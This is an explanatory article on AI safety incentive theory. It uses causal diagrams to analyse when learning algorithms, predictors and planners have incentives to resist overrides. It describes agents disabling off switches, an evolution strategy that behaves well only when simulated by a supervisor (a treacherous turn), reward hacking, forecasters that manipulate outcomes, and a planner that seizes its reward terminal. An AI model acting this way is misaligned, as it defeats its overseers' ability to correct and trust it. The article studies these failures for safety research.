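Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. An algorithm has the first, an adversarial state incentive, if it prefers policies that steer the environment towards states where overrides constrain the agent less. Such a policy might disable an off switch or hide from a supervisor.

An algorithm has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that avoid or weaken an override at the current step. For example, the algorithm might produce a network that falsely appears interpretable to an overseer. In an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

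Both are forms of response incentive, because the algorithm has to produce different policies for different override rules. To find them, Langlois and Everitt draw $\mathcal{P}_A$ as a node with arrows to the policy $\Pi$ and to every action. They then look for two paths from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to the same reward, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. The incentive depends on where the paths meet:

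- The paths $\mathcal{P}_A \to \Pi \to A_0$ and $\mathcal{P}_A \to A_0$ meet at an action before the path through the policy has reached any state. The diagram therefore admits an adversarial policy incentive.
- The paths $\mathcal{P}_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1$ and $\mathcal{P}_A \to A_1$ meet after a state, so the diagram admits an adversarial state incentive.

Reward maximisation corresponds to the full diagram, which admits both incentives. The diagram for Q-learning and virtual SARSA has no arrows from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to the actions and admits neither incentive. The diagram for empirical SARSA keeps the arrows from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to later actions but not to the current one, so it admits only the state incentive.

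### When the algorithms reach their objectives

An algorithm may never reach the policy that its objective describes. Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for tabular versions, which store a separate value for each state and action. The learning rates for each state-action pair must sum to infinity, while the sum of their squares must be finite. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit satisfies both conditions. The environment must also execute every action in every state infinitely often.

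Under these conditions, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the underlying MDP. Virtual SARSA converges to the same values if its policy also becomes greedy over time, meaning that it picks the highest-valued action.

Overrides can make the exploration condition hard to meet, since the agent may try an action that the environment never executes. Suppose the corridor's supervisor never lets a flagged agent move forward. A Q-learner whose values start at 0 would never learn that moving forward earns a reward of 1. It would keep valuing the flagged corridor at 0 and walking in at 0.5, so it would disable the override after all.

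In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) addressed this by letting interruptions fail at random. An interruption takes effect with a probability that approaches 1 slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

Empirical SARSA also needs its equations to have a solution, and they may not. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt with a discount factor of 0.9, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. If the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the environment executes action 2 instead.

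No policy here is greedy with respect to its own action values. Under a policy that always picks action 1, action 3 is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the agent should switch to it. Once the agent always picks action 3, that action is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, so the agent should switch back. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because action 3 is worth more than 2 under any mixture of them.

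### A supervisor that simulates the policy

Langlois and Everitt built an environment called Simulation-Oversight to test both incentives. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses this choice 10% of the time. In simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, the rewards for the same actions are 2 and 3.

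Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3. The team trained four algorithms for 10 million steps, and each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The rewards below follow from the environment's rules and account for the 10% of choices that are reversed.

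| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning's objective assigns a value of 2.8 to choosing reality because it omits the supervisor, so the agent keeps choosing reality even though the supervisor catches it every time. Empirical SARSA predicts the abort and chooses simulation instead. It doesn't learn to behave well there, because exploiting gives more reward. Behaving well in simulation helps only when the supervisor checks the policy before a real task, and the update for the simulated action doesn't include that benefit.

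The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation but exploits the flaw in the reward in the real world. It needed far more training data than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt compare this behaviour to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite getting less reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

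Reward alone would not have predicted these results. The three value-based algorithms began training with the intended policy because of how they broke ties. They earned a reward close to 2 at first, but all three then learned policies that earned less.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two gridworlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch gridworld, an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One tile on the way has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

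In the whisky gridworld, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. Drinking the whisky makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so the agent should walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the random actions away from the gold.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
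| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm either interfered with the switch or failed to avoid the whisky. An agent has to ignore changes to its actions to leave the switch alone, but it has to take them into account to avoid the whisky. An algorithm that makes an agent easier to supervise may therefore also fail to stop it from damaging itself.

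The designer can get both cases right by treating them differently. If the training data contains the action the drunk agent chose instead of the random one the environment executed, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of how the environment responds, and learns that drinking whisky makes the gold harder to reach. This works only if the override depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor that tests the policy in other states.

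Leike and colleagues had found that the action an agent learns from also affects whether it leaves its off switch alone. Their Rainbow agent, which uses a deep neural network and a form of Q-learning, left the switch alone only after they changed the code so that it learned from the executed action instead of the one it proposed.

The off-switch result is less certain than the table suggests. The final policies were consistent across runs, but virtual SARSA fluctuated between strategies during training, probably because of its fixed learning rate. The environment also doesn't strictly meet the exploration condition in the convergence proofs, because an interrupted agent enters a cell where the supervisor overrides every action it tries.

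### Why on-policy learning doesn't predict the result

An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following. An off-policy algorithm can learn about the best policy while following another. Leike and colleagues used this distinction to explain their results. A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function, is on-policy, and it learned to press the button. Rainbow is off-policy, but it learned to avoid the whisky when they gave it a SARSA update, which is on-policy.

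Orseau and Armstrong had used the same distinction. They describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended the shutdowns to change its task.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call a learning agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary SARSA does not. They also prove that SARSA gains it with a small change to its update, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption imposed.

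This modified algorithm corresponds to virtual SARSA. Langlois and Everitt classify virtual SARSA as on-policy because it evaluates the agent's current policy, but it converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they behave differently from virtual SARSA and from each other. Predicting how the SARSA variants and Q-learning respond requires knowing which next action the update uses.

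A small change to an algorithm can alter its incentives. Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates used rewards from three steps instead of one. Those rewards come from executed actions, so they include some of the whisky's effects.

MAMDPs extend the earlier theory by allowing overrides that depend on the whole policy. Orseau and Armstrong's work is more general in another way, because some of its results don't require an MDP. They prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so planning doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

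### Two diagrams of one learner

All four algorithms face the same causal process, in which overrides affect actions. The diagram of that process admits both adversarial incentives, yet Q-learning has neither. The theorem about response incentives still holds, because it describes optimal policies and Q-learning's policy isn't optimal for the MAMDP. The policy is optimal for the diagram that omits the effect of overrides, and that diagram correctly rules out both incentives.

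The environment and the reward function don't determine which diagram describes the learner's incentives. Langlois and Everitt first worked out which policy each objective produces, then drew a diagram for which that policy is optimal. The diagram explains why Q-learning doesn't interfere with the off switch, but an engineer couldn't have drawn it without studying the update rule.

An engineer needs the diagram that an algorithm optimises to predict the agent's choice, but also needs a diagram of the true process to predict the consequences of that choice. In the corridor, the Q-learner's diagram explains why the agent walks in, but it gives an expected reward of 1, while the true process gives 0.5.

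Empirical SARSA doesn't fit a complete diagram with a single decision, because its objective isn't a well-defined optimisation problem. Langlois and Everitt could draw only one step of the algorithm, holding the later policy fixed. In their progress post, Everitt and colleagues use an extra policy node to show that it optimises its actions separately rather than jointly.

Researchers can also draw the true process in more than one way. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives the agent's decision and the possibly modified action separate nodes, which makes clear that the agent can't observe the result of a modification before it decides. Langlois and Everitt instead draw an information link from the override rule to the policy, because an algorithm can learn about the rule during training.

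### Policy gradients and language models

Developers often train language models with policy gradients, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers could easily make such methods safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, in a problem with a single choice between actions that pay 1, 0 and −1. The environment favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi) = \frac{\exp(-3\pi(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-3\pi(a'))}.$$

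Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the best action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy chose the worst action with probability 0.65, which made the environment favour the best one, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm. Langlois and Everitt left a precise analysis of REINFORCE to future work.

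This is partly because REINFORCE adjusts the policy using $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. To maximise reward in a MAMDP, the algorithm would need $\nabla_\theta \log \mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi_\theta, s)$, which includes the policy's effect on the override. A standard policy gradient therefore doesn't directly reward the agent for making its policy look acceptable to a supervisor.

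Overrides that depend only on the state are easier to analyse. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that steps with a full override contribute nothing to the policy gradient. Let $g(s)$ be 1 in states where the override applies and 0 elsewhere, and let $G_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards. The gradient then has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (1 - g(s_t))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right].$$

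The agent learns nothing from the overridden step, but the returns for its earlier actions include what happened after the override. In the corridor, walking in brings an average return of 0.5 and disabling the override brings 0.8, so the gradient pushes the policy towards disabling it. This suggests that policy gradients create an adversarial state incentive, which fits A2C's use of the button, but it doesn't prove that every policy-gradient method will converge to that behaviour.

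The argument should carry over to GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models that compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. With a large enough group of attempts, those that disable the override would on average score better than those that walk in. But nobody seems to have directly extended the MAMDP analysis to GRPO or other policy-gradient methods for language models.

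In the closest work, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the gridworlds, but not on the off-switch or whisky ones. They tested the off-switch gridworld only on larger models that had not been trained in the gridworlds, and their prompts didn't explain the goal or the rewards.

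One of those models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. That result doesn't indicate what the model would do if training rewarded it for reaching the goal.

The GRPO experiments also show why a favourable gradient may not be enough. In a gridworld where the agent has to cross an island, models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and stopped the penalty for each step, even though reaching the goal would have earned far more. Çağatan and Zhao attribute such failures to poor exploration. A language model trained on the off-switch task might leave the button alone because it had never discovered what the button did.

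## Do the results apply to systems that only predict?

The algorithms in the previous section all learn from reward. A predictor only answers questions, and its designers train it for accuracy. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to show that even a predictor can have an incentive to influence the world, depending on where the correct answers come from.

In supervised learning, the decision node is the system's answer, $A$, and an information link runs from the question to $A$. The state, $S$, is the label, meaning the correct answer in the training data. The reward, $R$, depends on whether $A$ matches $S$. No arrow runs from $A$ to $S$, so no path leads from the decision through the label to the reward. This rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the label. Image recognition fits this diagram, since a classifier's answer can't change what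 is in the photograph. Theorem proving, where a program checks each proposed proof, fits it too.

The share-price forecaster from the first section doesn't fit this description if the market reacts to its answers. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a system might forecast that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then gets full reward. The arrow from $A$ to $S$ completes the path $A \to S \to R$, so the diagram admits an ICI on the state of the world.

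### A forecast that causes a crash

Suppose a system predicts whether the market will crash next week, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of a crash is 0.3, but it rises to 0.95 if the system forecasts a crash and people believe it. The table shows the expected score for each forecast.

| What determines the score | Forecast a crash | Forecast no crash | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
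| What happens after people read the forecast | 0.95 | 0.7 | Crash |
| Labels that the forecast can't affect | 0.3 | 0.7 | No crash |
| What happens when nobody reads the forecast | 0.3 | 0.7 | No crash |

In the top row, the system does best by causing the crash it forecasts. If it still forecast a crash but the market behaved as it would have after a forecast of no crash, its expected score would drop from 0.95 to 0.3. The system therefore has an ICI on the market. It also intends to influence the market in Carey's sense, because without that influence it would do better to forecast no crash.

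The bottom row describes a counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed for questions whose answers depend on how people react. One way to train it is to hide a random subset of its answers until the outcome is known and score only those. Everitt and colleagues draw it with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the second copy has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people read its answers.

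The oracle can still cause a crash. Suppose the market is already fragile, with a 0.6 chance of a crash if there is no forecast. The oracle's best answer would then be "crash", and people reading it would raise the chance to 0.95. The oracle gains nothing from this increase, so it is a side effect, like the agitation that the redesigned recommender caused. The forecast can also be wrong for the people who read it, if regulators respond to the warning by preventing the crash.

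A system trained on independent labels may also influence the world once people use it. Everitt and colleagues expect it to keep acting as if its answers had no effect on the labels, even if they do. They call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction", because after training its parameters are frozen and it no longer receives reward. On this view, an engineer should look for the arrow from answer to label in the training process, not in the deployed system's surroundings. This assumes that the system keeps pursuing its training objective, an assumption that a later section examines.

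### Forecasts that give a probability

Most predictors report probabilities, which designers evaluate with a scoring rule. Let $\mathrm{Score}(p, q)$ be the expected score for reporting probabilities $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$. The rule is strictly proper if, for every $q$, reporting $p = q$ scores higher than any other report. One example is the logarithmic score, the log of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Developers use the negative of this score as the loss when they train language models, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out.

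The guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasts don't change outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states this assumption explicitly, while most later work leaves it implicit. Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption. They write $f(p)$ for the true probabilities once the forecaster has reported $p$, and call a report honest if it is a fixed point, $f(p) = p$. A forecaster that maximises its score chooses the $p$ with the highest $\mathrm{Score}(p, f(p))$, which is usually not a fixed point.

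To see why, we can write any strictly proper rule as

$$\mathrm{Score}(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)^\top (q - p),$$

where $G(p)$ is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probabilities are $p$, and $g(p)$ is its gradient. Setting $q = f(p)$ and differentiating at a fixed point leaves $g(p)^\top Df(p)$, where $Df(p)$ measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. At an honest report, a tiny lie costs almost nothing in accuracy, but it moves the world a little, and moving the world in the right direction raises the score. Honesty is optimal only if this term happens to be zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth and suitably random $f$, this almost never happens, except perhaps when the best report gives some outcome a probability of 0.

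Suppose a forecast of a 30% chance of a crash leaves the chance at 30%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance by a fifth of a point. The only honest forecast is 30%. Under the quadratic score, another strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which has slope $4p - 2 = -0.8$ at $p = 0.3$. Multiplying by the influence of 0.2 gives −0.16, so the forecaster can raise its expected score by forecasting below 30%. Its expected score is highest when it forecasts about 23%, which makes the true chance about 29%.

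The gain comes from making the outcome easier to predict, and a forecaster with more influence can gain by causing a disaster. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and customers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Under the quadratic score, the best report is that a run is certain. This makes the true chance 94.6% and earns an expected score of 0.892, compared with 0.82 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%. The forecaster ends up both overstating the risk and creating most of it.

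In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, the best-scoring reports were an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. If there are only two outcomes and designers know a limit on the forecaster's influence, they can choose a scoring rule that makes its error as small as they like. But such rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might forecast badly where the reward for accuracy is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every $f$ within the limit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation, and offers a simple class of rules that discourage it in a model with two outcomes and audits.

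Even under a rule that ensures near-perfect accuracy, a forecaster may have several honest forecasts to choose from. When there are only two possible outcomes, it always prefers the highest or the lowest of these forecasts. It might therefore cause a bank run while reporting the run's probability almost exactly.

### Fitting the labels or choosing them

So far the forecaster has compared reports by what happens after each one. Ordinary supervised training instead adjusts the predictor to fit existing labels, even if earlier predictions helped produce them.

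Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave names to the two possible results in 2020. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the best score after accounting for its own influence. It is performatively stable if it is the best response to the data that it produces:

$$p^* \in \arg\max_p \mathrm{Score}(p, f(p^*)).$$

Here $f(p^*)$ stays fixed while $p$ varies. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best response to fixed probabilities is to report them, so every stable prediction is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several procedures lead to such predictions, including repeated retraining on the latest data and repeated gradient descent.

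With the mild influence in the crash example, retraining moves a predictor that starts at 0% to 24%, then 28.8%, and it eventually settles at 30%. In the bank-run example, retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60% and to 90% from any forecast above 60%. A predictor that happens to start above 60% can therefore produce a bank run, even though the training process doesn't favour one.

The yes-or-no crash forecast works the same way. After a "crash" forecast, 95% of labels are "crash", so fitting the labels keeps the forecast at "crash". After a "no crash" forecast, 70% of labels are "no crash", so that forecast also persists. A trial-and-error learner that compares average scores would switch from "no crash" to "crash", because "crash" averages 0.95 and "no crash" averages 0.7.

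All these learners face the same world, where the answer affects the label. As with Q-learning in the previous section, a correct diagram of that world isn't enough to predict how a learner will behave. An engineer also needs to know whether training gives an answer credit for changing its own label.

### How an outer loop can restore the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how easily training can start to give such credit. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For instance, a news recommender might drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which would improve its accuracy. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

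They built two very small tests. In the supervised one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops being random at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces it later. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

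In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 1/2 more reward at the current step but reduces its reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and defect. An agent that cooperates has learned to give up current reward to improve its own future inputs, which its designers meant to prevent.

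Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning in which an outer loop, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loss and reward functions stayed the same, but the learners often failed when populations were large and intervals were short.

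The outer loop ranks learners by results that their earlier outputs have affected. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches to defecting gains 1/2 for one step. After that it earns −1/2 per step while cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop tends to replace it. Selection therefore favours learners that behave as if they were planning for later steps, even though no individual learner does so.

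Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, but only after the researchers gave it an artificial memory of defecting and a favourable starting state. A Q-learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of each move comes right after that same move. It can therefore estimate that cooperating and defecting are about equally good, even though defecting always gives more immediate reward. This failure comes from misreading a correlation, and a correct diagram of the agent's objective would not have predicted it.

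Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up accuracy to make its environment easier, the next learner in that environment benefits instead. Context swapping reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. With ten learners and the shortest interval, however, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time in the unit tests.

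Context swapping had little effect in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, in which a small neural network predicted which of 10 types of article each of 10 types of user would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding population-based training to 20 such recommenders made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping may have failed to reduce these shifts because the copies of the environment drifted apart and each came to need different predictions.

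These were toy experiments, and the recommender simulation had influence on users built into it. Still, they show that a diagram of the loss function and the gradient updates can leave out the part of training that creates the incentive. The diagram has to include every step that uses the effects of a system's outputs to decide which parameters to keep. Besides gradient updates, these steps could include tuning the learning rate, choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its live performance, or a manager keeping whichever version users click on most.

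### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is an ambitious attempt to keep such arrows out of training. It answers questions by generating theories to explain its data and using them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by LawZero, the organisation developing the system, describes agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). The design keeps the intelligence but limits goal-directedness and affordances.

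Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to infer whether the product is safe.

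Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or select a Predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. In the diagrams, this requirement removes every arrow from the system's answers to its training signal. It would also rule out Krueger and colleagues' outer loop.

A critic writing in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this, because the Predictor learns to answer questions about the effects of its own answers, treating each published answer as an intervention. A prediction $q$ is consistent if

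$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate that $y$ is true given $x$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the published one. In words, the Predictor should still agree with its forecast after taking into account what publishing it would do. No training signal flows back through $\tilde{Q}$, so the Predictor can forecast its influence without getting any credit for it.

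In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be consistent, so something has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to a scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor that follows explicit, auditable rules. The scaffold might publish the 10% forecast because it carries the lowest risk of harm. That would be sensible, but it would also be a decision based on consequences, so a diagram of the whole system would need a decision node for the scaffold and a path from the published answer to harm. The design keeps the incentive in the system but moves it to the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

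Accuracy alone can't prevent a Predictor from steering the world, because sometimes more than one forecast would be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor gives any probability between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the true probability. An accurate Predictor could therefore push the number towards 5 by giving a high probability of an increase when the number is below 5 and a low probability when it is above 5.

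Their formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out for any predictor that satisfies it. Such a predictor has to treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 5 would have to come with an equal pull towards −5. But the predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They require this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, and they admit that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

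The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of some specified harm above a threshold even with a safety filter in place:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a billion, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

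Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards harm. The second argument is weaker. Training selects very strongly for capable systems, which are extremely rare among random networks, and not rewarding harm doesn't prove that capability and danger are unrelated. They acknowledge that the two could be accidentally correlated, and the theorem assumes a limit on this effect instead of deriving one.

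The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. The paper specifies what the data-processing step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. According to the 2025 proposal, agency might also emerge despite the design. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the world is demanding agents with goals, and suggested that a non-agentic predictor could help monitor them in the short term.

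### Pretrained language models

The 2025 proposal compares Scientist AI to a pretrained language model because neither acts to bring about a preferred state of the world. Pretraining resembles the supervised diagram. The question is a passage of text, the answer is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the label is the token that comes next. If the corpus was finished before training began, the model's outputs cannot change that label.

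The model's predictions can't change later questions during pretraining either, because the text before each token comes from the corpus and not from the model's own output. When a model writes a conversation, its output does affect what it predicts next, and it could make later text easier to predict by steering towards repetition. But pretraining never rewards this, so the diagram shows no incentive to do it.

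Whether the supervised diagram applies depends on the whole training process. If developers use held-out text to choose the learning rate and the final checkpoint, it still applies. If they choose the checkpoint that keeps test users talking longest, the diagram needs a path from the model's outputs through the users to the choice of checkpoint, even though the loss function hasn't changed.

The supervised diagram rules out an incentive to change the labels, but it doesn't restrict what the labels contain, so a pretrained model that fits the diagram perfectly can still produce manipulative text. If the most likely continuation of a document is a fraudster's email, an accurate model will write one. Bengio and colleagues worry that models trained to imitate people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. This is partly why they treat statements in their dataset as evidence about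 the speaker. They would not build their Predictor from a pretrained language model, although they say experiments with one could help test the approach.

Some of a model's published outputs will probably end up in the training data of later models. If each round of training treats its corpus as fixed, the supervised diagram still describes that round, and no model gains by influencing its successors' data. But over several rounds, the process resembles the repeated retraining that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse. Suppose the first model predicts a 70% chance of a bank run, customers react, and the next model is trained on news reports of what happened. With the numbers in the bank-run example, later models' predictions would drift towards 90%, even though a diagram of any single round would show no incentive to cause a bank run.

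Bengio and colleagues allow a later dataset to include the observed effects of a Predictor's answers as ordinary evidence, but those effects must not determine which future Predictors are kept. The second rule may be harder to follow, because it applies to the organisation as well as its code. If a company drops model designs whose published forecasts were wrong and builds on those whose forecasts came true, it acts as an outer selection loop. Over several generations, it could favour models that make their forecasts come true, even if every training run used a fixed corpus.

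Developers can also make a model's outputs affect its training directly, by having people rate its answers and using the ratings as rewards. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people this way amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. A model trained with these rewards is no longer only a predictor, and the supervised diagram doesn't describe this stage of its training.

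## Do the results apply to planners and to hybrid systems?

A planner fits the definitions more closely than any other kind of system. Its designers write down a utility function, and the planner searches for the policy that maximises it. But it searches in a model of the world, so its incentives depend on the arrows in that model. That model can differ from the world, either by design or because of errors in learning. Hybrid systems are harder to draw as diagrams because their decision and utility nodes change from one stage of training to the next.

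### One planner, two diagrams

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws two diagrams for each agent. The learning world contains the agent, its real environment and a growing record of what the agent has observed. The planning world is a model that the agent builds from this record to choose its next action. At each time step, his basic planner does four things:

1. Its learning system turns the record $o$ into a prediction function $L = \mathcal{L}(o)$, which estimates how the environment responds to actions.
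2. It builds a planning world that starts from the current state, changes according to $L$ and gives rewards according to the designers' function $R$.
3. It searches for the policy with the highest expected utility in the planning world.
4. It takes that policy's first action in the real environment and adds the result to the record.

The decision and utility nodes are all in the planning world. In the learning world, the action is just the output of this procedure.

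This helps Holtman answer the common argument that an intelligent enough agent will see that its stop button could reduce its reward and will disable the button. If designers build a planning world where pressing the button does nothing, the agent gains nothing directly by protecting itself from the button, and greater intelligence only makes it better at finding good policies for that world. Holtman calls this approach counterfactual planning, because the agent plans in a model that its designers deliberately made inaccurate.

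### An agent that accepts a new goal

One of Holtman's counterfactual planners, like his agent with the safety layer, has an input terminal for new reward functions. The terminal's signal at time $t$, $I_t$, contains the function used to compute the reward at that step.

In an accurate planning world, the agent's action can change the next signal, which determines the next reward. Suppose the terminal contains a function that counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that always returns $10^{10000}$. Holtman's safer agent has the same two options but uses an edited planning world. The table shows the predicted rewards in each planning world.

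| First action | Reward now | Next reward, accurate model | Next reward, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Enter the new function | 0 | $10^{10000}$ | At most 10 |

With the accurate model, the agent takes over the terminal. Even a 1% chance of winning a fight with the people guarding it would be worth the risk.

In the edited model, all later rewards use the function from the current signal, $I_0$, and later actions no longer depend on later signals. Changing the terminal therefore has no effect on the predicted rewards, so the agent makes paperclips.

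People can still enter a new function at the real terminal. The agent reads it as the current signal at the next step and builds a new planning world around it. The agent therefore accepts corrections that it never plans for, much like the TI-ignoring agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds.

Holtman states that this agent behaves exactly like his earlier one, which had a balancing term in its reward. For the earlier agent, an engineer had to know that the balancing term compensated exactly before drawing a diagram without the incentive. For this agent, the designers remove the path, so an engineer can see from the planning diagram that the incentive is absent. A diagram of the learning world would not show this, because the real agent can still affect its terminal.

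### What the planning model still contains
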